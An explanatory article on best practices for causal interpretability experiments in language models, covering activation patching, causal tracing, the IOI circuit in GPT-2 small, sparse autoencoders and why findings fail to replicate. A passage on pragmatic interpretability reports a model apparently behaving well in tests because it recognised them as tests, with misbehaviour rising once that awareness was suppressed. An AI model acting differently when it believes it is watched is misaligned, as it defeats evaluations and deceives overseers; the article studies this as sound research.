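# Best practices for causal interpretability experiments, and why interpretability results often fail to replicate

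## What a causal interpretability experiment is and what counts as replicating it

Causal interpretability is the study of neural networks by intervention. A researcher changes something inside a network while it processes an input, measures how the output changes, and infers which parts of the network produce the behaviour. Most of this work now concerns language models, whose internal workings are learned in training rather than designed. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why this matters. A model that refuses a request may do so because of an internal representation of toxicity, or because of something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. On many prompts, nobody could tell which from the output alone.

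Published causal interpretability findings often shift, and sometimes disappear, when another team changes the prompts, the intervention, the measure or the model. Whether that counts as a failed replication depends on what the first team did and how much of it the second team repeated.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads from it and adds its output to it.

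Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and writes information about those tokens into the residual stream at the current position. Researchers say the head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The experimenter changes a component's activations, which are the numbers it computes on a particular prompt.

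### Activation patching in three runs

The basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and favours "Paris". The experimenter saves the activations of the components under study.
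2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome". The experimenter records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything after that component recomputes as normal.

If the patched run moves the output towards "Paris", the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experimenter then repeats the patched run for every other component of interest, such as every attention head in the model.

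Both prompts are in English, name a landmark, and ask for a location. A component that handles only these shared features has much the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a positive result locates the components that handle the difference between the two prompts, and that it holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Researchers still disagree about the best way to make the corrupted prompt.

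The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". To compare components, researchers rescale it:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5. In the clean run, "Paris" is about 55 times as likely as "Rome". In the corrupted run, "Rome" is about 7 times as likely as "Paris", and in the patched run "Paris" is again more likely, by a factor of about 2.7. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The effect can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched value of −3 would give −1/6, which means the component's clean activation pushes the model away from the right answer.

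A component's saved activation already reflects what earlier layers computed from the Eiffel Tower prompt, so a late component can score highly by passing on their results. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the component performs half of the computation, and the scores of different components need not add up to 1.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The experimenter sets the component's activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another input, and checks which of the model's behaviors break. Setting it to zero or to an average is less precise than patching between matched prompts, because it disturbs all the information the component carries, including what the two prompts share.

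### From looking to intervening

Researchers adopted these methods fairly late. According to Mueller and colleagues' history, the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, studied networks small enough for researchers to inspect every weight. Through the 1990s, others extracted rules from somewhat larger networks. By the early 2010s, networks were too large for this, and the field turned to faster methods, many of which produced pictures. Feature visualisation searches for the image that most strongly activates a given unit. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that seem to matter most to the output. An attention map shows how much weight the model gives to each word. Researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property such as part of speech from the activations. These methods can reveal correlations, but none of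 them changes the network to see what happens. The first interventions on activations in the current style date from 2017 and 2018, and the approach spread after 2020, when Vig and colleagues published a method for scoring the causal importance of neurons and attention heads.

An attention map can look convincing without testing what caused a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined a model that had classified a film review as negative. Its attention map emphasized the word "waste", which looks like a good reason for that prediction. They then searched for other attention weights and found a set that emphasized "was" but left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the attention weights of trained text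 classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to which inputs matter.

This result has limits. The film-review model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. In a simpler feedforward model trained on the same kind of review, attention agreed much better with a gradient-based measure of importance (a rank correlation of about 0.65, against 0.37 for the recurrent model). The published reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), identified the argument's premise that an attention map cannot explain a prediction if other maps fit equally well. A reader who rejects that premise can keep the map as one possible explanation. But it took an intervention to show that the map by itself gives no reason to prefer "waste" to "was".

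Feature visualisation has a similar problem. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) wired six units together inside an image classifier so that one of them responded to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a donut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody expects such a circuit to arise by accident, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images, which is a problem for a method meant to explain how networks process natural images. Some saliency methods produce almost the same map after a researcher randomises the network's weights.

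Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, collected cases like these and argued that interpretability had relied too much on intuition. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated it, the network detected sentiment nearly as well as before, which showed that the network barely depended on this neuron for the task. Leavitt and Morcos recommend hypotheses that could turn out wrong, especially predictions about how a given change inside the network will affect its output.

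Interventions can also be hard to interpret, because when an experimenter ablates one part of a network, another part may take over and produce a null result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses of causal work as weakly to moderately falsifiable, more so than those based on heatmaps. It argues that to make them more falsifiable, researchers need stable causal units, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure.

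### The standard test case

Much of the evidence on how well causal findings hold up comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), and one small model, GPT-2 small. An example of the task is completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. They attributed this to a circuit (a subset of components that carries out the behaviour) with 26 heads of seven kinds.

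| Kind of head | What it does in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | At "and", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "and", and so also signal the repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
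| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to, and so work against the right answer |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over much of the copying if an experimenter ablates the name movers |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads they had not expected compensated.

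Over 100,000 prompts, the full model's average logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56. Wang and colleagues then kept the circuit and ablated the rest of the attention heads' activity, replacing it with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, but left the MLP layers intact. The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. This comparison tests faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour.

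Even the reported performance of GPT-2 small on the IOI task differs between papers. Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The scoring rule probably explains most of the gap. A model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score some third word above both, and Wang and colleagues measured an average probability of only 49% for the right name.

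### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproduction, replication and generalisation. Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data. Replication means redoing the study independently, with new data, to answer the same question. Generalisation concerns whether the result holds in other settings, which for interpretability means new kinds of prompt, new models or new methods.

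Some fields use these words differently. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces these meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate" in computing to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, and shows that analytical chemists use "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories with different equipment. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used to define the words as the experimental sciences do. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means what a "Results Reproduced" badge has meant since May 2020. Interpretability researchers also use the words loosely, so it is safer to check what a team did than to rely on the word it used.

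To reproduce the IOI result, a team would run Wang and colleagues' released code on GPT-2 small with the same 15 sentence templates and check whether it gives the reported figures of 3.56 and 87%. The figures need not match to the last digit, because the code fills the templates with random names, and the paper gives the full model's logit difference as 3.56 in one place and 3.55 in another. A match would confirm that the code produces the reported numbers but not that the code is correct, since, as the National Academies point out, a rerun repeats any unnoticed error.

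Zhang and Nanda's work on the same task is close to a replication. They drew 500 prompts from the same distribution, patched each head's whole output in GPT-2 small, and counted a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. With a name swap as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, they found both negative name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers. Every head they found belonged to the original circuit, which supports the original result for those heads. The heads they missed are only weak evidence against it, because Wang and colleagues used path patching, a finer method that changes a head's effect only along chosen connections. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit takes both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

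A study that changes the method more is on the border between replication and generalisation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) studied IOI in GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The resulting circuits agreed closely with the published heads. They also differed slightly depending on which name came first, a distinction earlier work had not drawn. The detailed interpretation is based on only two example sentences.

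AI systems can now attempt replications too, but these may not be independent of the original work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) has a model repeat an experiment in a fresh session without the original report, so that it cannot copy the conclusions. That precaution is too weak for IOI, because an agent may recall the circuit's heads instead of finding them by experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit down to individual head numbers.

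*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested the IOI results on a larger model, GPT-2 Medium. The paper calls this reproducing the results, but by the definitions above it is generalisation. All the components of the original circuit were present, with one change. The single active negative head, head 1 in layer 19, attended only to the second mention of the subject and lowered that name's score. In the example sentence it would lower the score of "John", which helps the model choose the right name, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small hurt performance.

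Whether the two models then have the same circuit depends on what counts as "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a function to appear in the same numbered head, even in two models with the same architecture and training data. Researchers who claim that a circuit generalises therefore have to specify what carries over, such as what the heads do, roughly how deep in the network they sit, or how they connect to one another.

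## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

The claim "Layer 14 handles refusal" is hard to prove wrong because "handles" doesn't specify how large an effect to expect. If ablating the layer lowers the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 80%, one reader could call that support because refusals fell, and another could call it a refutation because most of them remain. A testable version would be "Replacing layer 14's activations with their average over harmless requests will at least halve the refusal rate on these 500 harmful requests." A fall from 90% to 80% would contradict that claim.

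### Estimands, interventions and rival explanations

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should borrow their vocabulary from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causes from correlations. They want researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class for every claim.

The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if the researcher could compute it exactly. The claim "the model represents honesty" could refer to either of two estimands, how accurately a classifier can read honesty off a layer or how much the output changes when the researcher alters honesty in that layer.

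The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers, such as setting activations to zero, swapping them between prompts or adding a vector to them.

The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a direction in the activations separates honest answers from dishonest ones, but the honest answers in the dataset are also more formal. Then "honesty" and "formality" are both in the class. More data of the same kind will not help, because the researcher needs examples in which one varies without the other. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. An estimand is identifiable if every explanation in the class gives it the same value.

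### Refusal at three levels

Claims also differ in the evidence they need. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference, distinguishes three levels of claims: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses some harmful requests and complies with others. Below, *y* is whether the model refuses and *h* is its activations at one layer.

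At the level of association, the researcher runs many prompts, records *h*, and trains a probe to predict refusal, without intervening on the model. If the probe succeeds, then p(*y* | *h*) ≠ p(*y*), meaning that the activations carry information about whether the model will refuse. This justifies the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal here or that this layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect some other concept, such as a mention of weapons, that affects both *h* and the refusal.

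At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces *h* with a chosen value *h̃*, runs the rest of the network, and compares p(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with p(*y*), where "do" means that the researcher set the value. If the refusal rate changes, the researcher can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, because intervening elsewhere might work as well, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

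A counterfactual claim is about a single run. Suppose a model received a jailbreak prompt *x*₀, computed activations *h*₀ and gave a harmful answer *y*₀. The counterfactual question is which activations would have made it refuse. A sound answer supports a claim about that run, but not about other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching is only one step of Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question. The researcher must also infer which unrecorded factors shaped the original run and hold them fixed. Their point seems stronger for claims about concepts than for claims about activations. A network without random sampling gives the same output every time, so rerunning the prompt with new activations can check the claim "with this vector in layer 14, the model would have refused". But the claim "if the model had recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused"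 also requires an argument that the vector represents recognising harm and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching amounts to a true counterfactual.

### The same test for three common methods

Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers hope to conclude from three methods with what the evidence supports. The last column adds the evidence that would help to support the hoped-for conclusions.

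| Method | Hoped-for conclusion | What the evidence supports | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | The learned features are a unique set of concepts (counterfactual) | A sparse set of features reconstructs the activations well (association) | Data in which the concepts vary separately, and reasons to think that no other set of features fits as well |
| Automatic feature descriptions | The feature stands for the concept in its description (counterfactual) | The description predicts which new texts activate the feature (association) | Interventions on the feature, and texts that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it |
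| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour (counterfactual) | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention) | Tests of rival circuits, since several can fit the same evidence |

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with more than one set of features. Its encoder turns activations into features, and its decoder turns them back. Without the sparsity requirement, you could scramble the features in any reversible way and get exactly as good a reconstruction, as long as the decoder unscrambled them first. A feature that meant "speech" in one solution might be a blend of speech and music in another. Requiring sparse features rules out many of these alternatives, but several different sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

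Joshi and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to measure how often claims are stronger than their evidence. Of the 185 claims it could grade, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their method supported, and 23 were two levels too high. The average rate of overstated claims was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work. The rate was no higher in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

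These figures depend heavily on how the grader reads a few words. The overall rate falls to 47% if claims whose only fault is a conventional phrase such as "the circuit" do not count. Seven models given the same instructions produced rates from 34% to 66%. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in its grading instructions and as a claim of association in its checklist for authors. The study is therefore better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that half the claims in the field are too strong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign that the field's findings are unreliable. An author can avoid this ambiguity by writing down the estimand.

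### A case where the evidence and the claim came apart

A claim can also go wrong without moving up a level if the evidence comes from one kind of intervention and the claim is about another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which tested whether locating a fact in a language model shows where to edit it.

Researchers usually used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. They added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a group of layers brought it back to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54. Researchers took a large effect as a sign that those layers stored the fact. ROME, which changes a fact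 by rewriting weights in one MLP layer, took its default layer from averaged tracing results.

If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best on facts with a large tracing effect at the edited layer. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a falsehood at each of nine layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

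At layer 6, the default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held in settings with more variation, when Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of task, including erasing and strengthening a fact. In these settings, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest in a task that used the same noised prompts as causal tracing.

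In Joshi and colleagues' terms, both experiments are interventions, but they have different estimands. Causal tracing measures the effect of changing activations during one run, while ROME's success measures the effect of changing weights. Hase and colleagues similarly think that tracing may well show where information is located during a run, but that the best place to edit is a separate question.

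Later work on newer models has mostly produced similar results. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In both kinds, tracing pointed to early to middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. In the diffusion models, the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them. Tracing the same fact can also lead to different layers depending on how it is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that three ways of saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layers 16, 12 and 20, though it gives only a handful of such examples.

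Researchers also argue in the other direction, inferring where a behavior is located from a successful edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to pick the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than adding one at 16 random heads, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random sets now often did as well as the chosen heads, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The original comparison had shown which heads worked best with a simple steering vector, but even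 with such a small p-value, it did not establish that truthfulness was located in those heads.

Where an edit is made can still matter. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edited facts in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that choosing components by causal tracing was often no better than updating the whole model. But when they edited only the MLP layers that look up facts about the subject, the edits held up better on multiple-choice versions of the questions and after retraining on some of the original facts. For athletes, they chose the layers where a probe for the athlete's sport suddenly became accurate.

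In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and let only a preselected set of weights learn from those texts. Existing methods for making a model forget targeted those weights very imprecisely, and the details could be recovered afterwards. A simple method aimed at the right weights erased the details much more robustly. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may be harder to isolate than planted ones. Still, this result and Guo and colleagues' favour a narrow reading of the 2023 finding, in which causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit but a better guide may exist.

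### Judging a finding by what it can do

Other researchers would judge a finding mainly by whether it helps with a task. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had shifted away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly yet.

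The main example in Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts that announced a test and on prompts that announced a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

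The team's experience with SAEs pushed it in the same direction. It spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but later judged that it had learned little about what they were good for. It learned more from proxy tasks. The team had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. SAEs were useful, though, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

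Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. In the Sonnet result, for example, the model may misbehave when it does not suspect a test, or the subtracted vector may also have carried concepts related to misalignment, so that removing it caused the misbehaviour. Misbehaviour would rise in the test under either explanation, but the two differ on how the model behaves with real users. Nanda and colleagues raise the second possibility but doubt that it is what happened. They also warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and would then miss strategic deception.

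Both sides accept that success on a proxy may not carry over. Joshi and colleagues say that researchers can use causal assumptions to predict when it will, but they leave testing such predictions to future work. They cite the failure of SAE probes as an example, but researchers found that failure through the kind of experiment the pragmatists recommend. For now, the causal framework is most useful for listing rival explanations, which researchers can then test against each other with a proxy task. Nanda and colleagues allow for this, since one of their example proxy tasks is predicting that intervention X will have effect Y.

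*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler baselines on some metric, they will stop asking what those methods taught them about the model. Predicting an intervention's effect partly addresses this concern, because the prediction can be wrong even when the metric improves.

### A template for a testable claim

The template below has seven entries to fill in before running the experiment. The example uses a natural guess about the IOI task, that GPT-2 small depends on its name mover heads to choose the right name.

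| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | All the name mover heads in GPT-2 small |
| Behaviour | Preferring the name that occurs once to the name that occurs twice |
| Prompts | New sentences from the 15 original IOI templates, with random names |
| Intervention | Replace the heads' outputs with their averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names |
| Measure | Average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, which is 3.56 in the intact model |
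| Predicted size | A fall of at least half, to 1.78 or lower |
| Refuting result | The logit difference stays above 1.78 |

Wang and colleagues measured a fall of only 5%, to about 3.4, which contradicts this claim. The claim "the name movers are involved in the task" would have been consistent with that result, so nobody would have had a reason to look for the backup heads.

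## Choosing the corrupted prompt, the intervention and the measure

An experimenter using activation patching makes five decisions: how to corrupt the prompt, which way to patch, what value to put in, how to score the output, and whether to patch one layer at a time or several. Experimenters who decide differently can find different circuits in the same model. Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of several of these choices in 2023, using models from 2019 to 2021 with at most 6 billion parameters. Later work has tested some of these choices on newer models.

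### Random noise or a similar word

Causal tracing corrupts a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens (a token's embedding is the list of numbers that enters the first layer). The noise usually has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and the resulting embeddings match no word. Researchers can instead replace the subject with a similar one that has the same number of tokens, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". The prompt is then still a sentence the model could receive in normal use.

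Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, which gave the right answer an average probability of 49%. They corrupted the subject, then restored the clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token in windows of five neighbouring layers. With noise, the effect of restoring these outputs had a clear peak around layer 16. Earlier work had taken this peak as a sign that the early to middle MLP layers recall facts, but it almost disappeared when they swapped the subject instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

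Noise doesn't always exaggerate the result. When single MLP layers in GPT-J were patched on arithmetic problems, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did for addition and subtraction, and nearly the same result for multiplication. A researcher therefore can't correct an old result by assuming that the noise inflated it.

The choice also changed which heads they found on the IOI task. They corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts, either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary". The table shows how many heads of each kind stood out when the measure was the probability of the right name.

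| Kind of head | Found with a name swap | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution, meaning that its layers receive inputs unlike those in training. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, they gave the new correct name about as much. After noise, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

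A split could simply mean that the model had lost the information about which name occurred twice. A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence. The S-inhibition heads largely control where the name movers attend, so restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values should repair the behaviour. After a swap, this restored the whole logit difference (a normalised effect of 1.04). After noise, it restored only about half (0.49), so the noise had damaged something else as well. Noise also made one duplicate token head look harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps. The head is in the first layer and reads the noised embeddings directly.

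Newer models can detect noise added to their activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers showed models two sentences, added noise while the model processed one of them, and asked which one. Once the noise was strong enough, every model was right around 80% of the time or more, and most were always right.

Strange activations don't necessarily lead to wrong conclusions, though. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French when it reads a particular three-word Latin phrase. They corrupted the phrase with noise and patched 128 heads in the early layers one at a time, and the strongest head restored about 3% of the effect. With the phrase's nine tokens in random order, every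 head's effect was close to zero, so the noise alone does not explain the result. However, Zhang and Nanda had earlier found mostly different heads with noise than with a swap, on a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. The heads from the swap agreed much better with previously identified circuits.

Swapping a word for a similar one of the same length is a better default than adding noise. Noise can be used when no such word exists, but the result can depend on how strong the noise is, because slightly weaker noise may let the model recover the right answer and much stronger noise may disrupt its other abilities.

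### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence, each of which exposes a different part of the computation. The table adapts four of them to "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
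|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | The right answer becomes "John", which is the first name instead of the second | Where the model keeps the right name or its position |
| Mary, John … Mary | The right answer becomes "John", which is still the second name | Where the model keeps the right name, but not its position |
| John, Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | How the model detects and uses the repeat |
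| Alice, Bob … Charlie | All the names change and none occurs twice | Nearly everything specific to the task |

This explains why Zhang and Nanda found different heads when they changed the corruption. With the first corruption in the table, they missed two of the three name movers. They then replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names and left the second "John" alone. Measured by logit difference, only the three name movers and both negative name movers now stood out. The S-inhibition heads, which the first corruption had exposed, no longer did. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would have missed part of the circuit without knowing it.

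For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend changing everything the circuit supposedly handles, then corrupting every component outside the circuit and checking that the behaviour remains.

### Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones

The three-run experiment described earlier uses a restoring patch, which inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. A corrupting patch inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Researchers usually call the first denoising and the second noising, even when the experiment involves no random noise.

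A restoring patch tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while a corrupting patch tests whether keeping that activation clean is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that these tests can give different answers. In both circuits, a component C reads from A and B and controls the output.

| Circuit | Restore A while B stays corrupted | Corrupt A while B stays clean |
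|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | Nothing changes, so A looks irrelevant | The behaviour breaks, so A looks important |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | The behaviour returns, so A looks important | Nothing changes, so A looks irrelevant |

In real transformers, a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND, and a head with a backup behaves like an OR.

A component can be sufficient to restore an output without being the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Both the head and the neuron can be identified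 with corrupting patches.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two directions measure different quantities. For any component:

restoring effect = (corrupted prompt with the component's clean value) − (corrupted prompt)

corrupting effect = (clean prompt) − (clean prompt with the component's corrupted value)

Each bracket stands for the logit difference in that run. The interaction is the corrupting effect minus the restoring effect, and it measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, one of the IOI name movers, had a restoring effect of 2.575 and a corrupting effect of 0.294, so its interaction was −2.281. Of the model's 144 heads, it ranked first by restoring effect and twelfth by corrupting effect.

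Each direction also missed a different group of heads. Four backup name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoring effect, but between 15th and 128th by corrupting effect. The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads all ranked in the top 26 (the size of the published circuit) by corrupting effect, but only one did by restoring effect. These heads help the model detect and use a repeated name, and the corrupted prompts here had three unrelated names, so there was no repeat to detect.

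The disagreement depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the interaction shrinks when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations, and vanishes when the later layers respond linearly to the change. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 with a name swap and 0.509 with three unrelated names. It fell to 0.15 with the unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, and to 0.10 on the task with years in GPT-2 XL.

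Using two very similar prompts makes the patching directions agree, but it can hide heads that a different pair would reveal. With the name swap, the ranking from the corrupting direction left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranked second when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. Patching in both directions and treating a large disagreement as a finding about how the component works with others is safer.

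### What to put in the component's place

Some replacement values are simpler than Wang and colleagues' averages over sentences with unrelated names. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) added a new one, a constant trained to do as little damage as possible.

| Replacement value | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including the part of the output that is the same on every prompt | Later layers may rely on that constant part |
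| Average over the task's prompts | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt | The average may match no real input |
| Value from a random other prompt (resampling) | Information about the current prompt | It inserts information about the other prompt |
| Value from a matched prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | Someone has to construct the matched prompts, and some tasks have no suitable ones |
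| Optimised constant | All information about the current prompt | It requires training, and some damage from the replacement itself may remain |

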